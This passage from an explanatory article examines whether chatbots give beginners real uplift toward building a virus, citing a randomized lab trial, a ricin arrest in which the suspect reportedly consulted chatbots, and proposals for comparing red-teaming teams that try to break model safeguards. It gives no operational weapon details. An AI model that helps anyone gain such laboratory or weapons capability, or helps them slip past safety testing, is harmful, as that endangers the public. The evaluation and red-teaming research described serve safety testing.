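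The poliovirus conversations have a different weakness. Experts judged the text accurate, but no beginner tried to follow it. Kathleen Vogel, who studied the team that first made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, found that one preparatory step depended on skill that the published method didn't convey. A reader could therefore fail at that step even if a chatbot described it correctly.

This dispute affects how much a company should trust its own specialists. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, testers with years of lab experience are the best judges of an answer because they know what the text leaves out. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the same testers may reassure the company too easily, because they remember how long it took them to learn and assume everyone else will need as long.

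### 153 beginners in a laboratory

From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. It published the results in February 2026. It randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group that could use chatbots and a group that had only the internet. Both groups attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

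| | With chatbots (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main sequence of tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

Chatbots made no significant difference to the main result. The group with chatbots did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so chatbots could also have reduced the chance of success.

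These results contradict the stronger claims on both sides. Accurate text didn't enable many beginners to do the work, so Brent and McKelvey seem to have inferred too quickly that good instructions lead to a working result. But nine of the 153 completed the sequence over a single summer, five of them without a chatbot, which should have been impossible if the work required years of apprenticeship. The beginners did have advantages that an attacker might lack, since the organisers provided a working laboratory and the work didn't have to be hidden from the police.

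The trial was also too small to rule out a worrying effect. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had, to be likely to detect a doubling of the completion rate from about 7% to 13%. The participants used chatbots from mid-2025, and later models may explain mistakes better or read a photograph of a failed experiment more accurately. Repeating the trial with current models would be expensive, but developers would learn more from it than from another written test on which models already beat most virologists.

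The New York Times similarly reported that in research of this kind, including a study backed by AI companies, chatbots could help novices learn certain laboratory skills but weren't particularly helpful with the whole range of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch.

None of this addresses Kuhn's and Palacios's concern about experienced people, who already have the tacit knowledge that the beginners lacked. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old physician and accused him of trying to extract ricin, a poison, for an attack on behalf of Islamic State. An investigator said he had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. The physician is neither a weapons scientist nor a beginner, and a trial that recruits only beginners can't measure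 how much a chatbot would help someone like him.

### Comparing testers on the same model

GAO's test and the scientists' transcripts can't show directly whether weapons specialists find more than other testers, because different people tested different subjects. OpenAI came a little closer to a direct comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which both SecureBio and four private red-teaming firms examined. But SecureBio measured how often the model refused, while the firms tried to break its safeguards, so the results don't show which kind of tester is better.

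In a proper comparison, a team of weapons specialists, a team of academic scientists, and a team of hackers with automated tools would each test the same model for the same number of hours. A separate panel would then judge every finding without knowing which team had made it. Counting the findings wouldn't be enough to compare the teams, since a team that reports 40 alarming answers, 35 of them nonsense, has mostly created extra work for the people who check them.

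The overlap between the teams' findings would be as useful as their scores, because it gives an estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Suppose the hackers find eight real failures and the specialists find nine, including three of the hackers' eight, or 37.5%. If the specialists found the same share of all the model's failures, the total is about 24, and the two teams together have found only 14. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the teams search independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. If both teams tend to find the same obvious failures, the true total is higher than 24.

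If hackers and weapons specialists found few of the same problems, that would be a reason to employ both, even if one group found far more. If the hackers found nearly everything the specialists did, a company could save its specialists for judging answers, as GAO did. GAO could start cheaply by giving a few bomb disposal officers 12 hours each with the current versions of the same four chatbots, and having its own investigators retest them for the same time.
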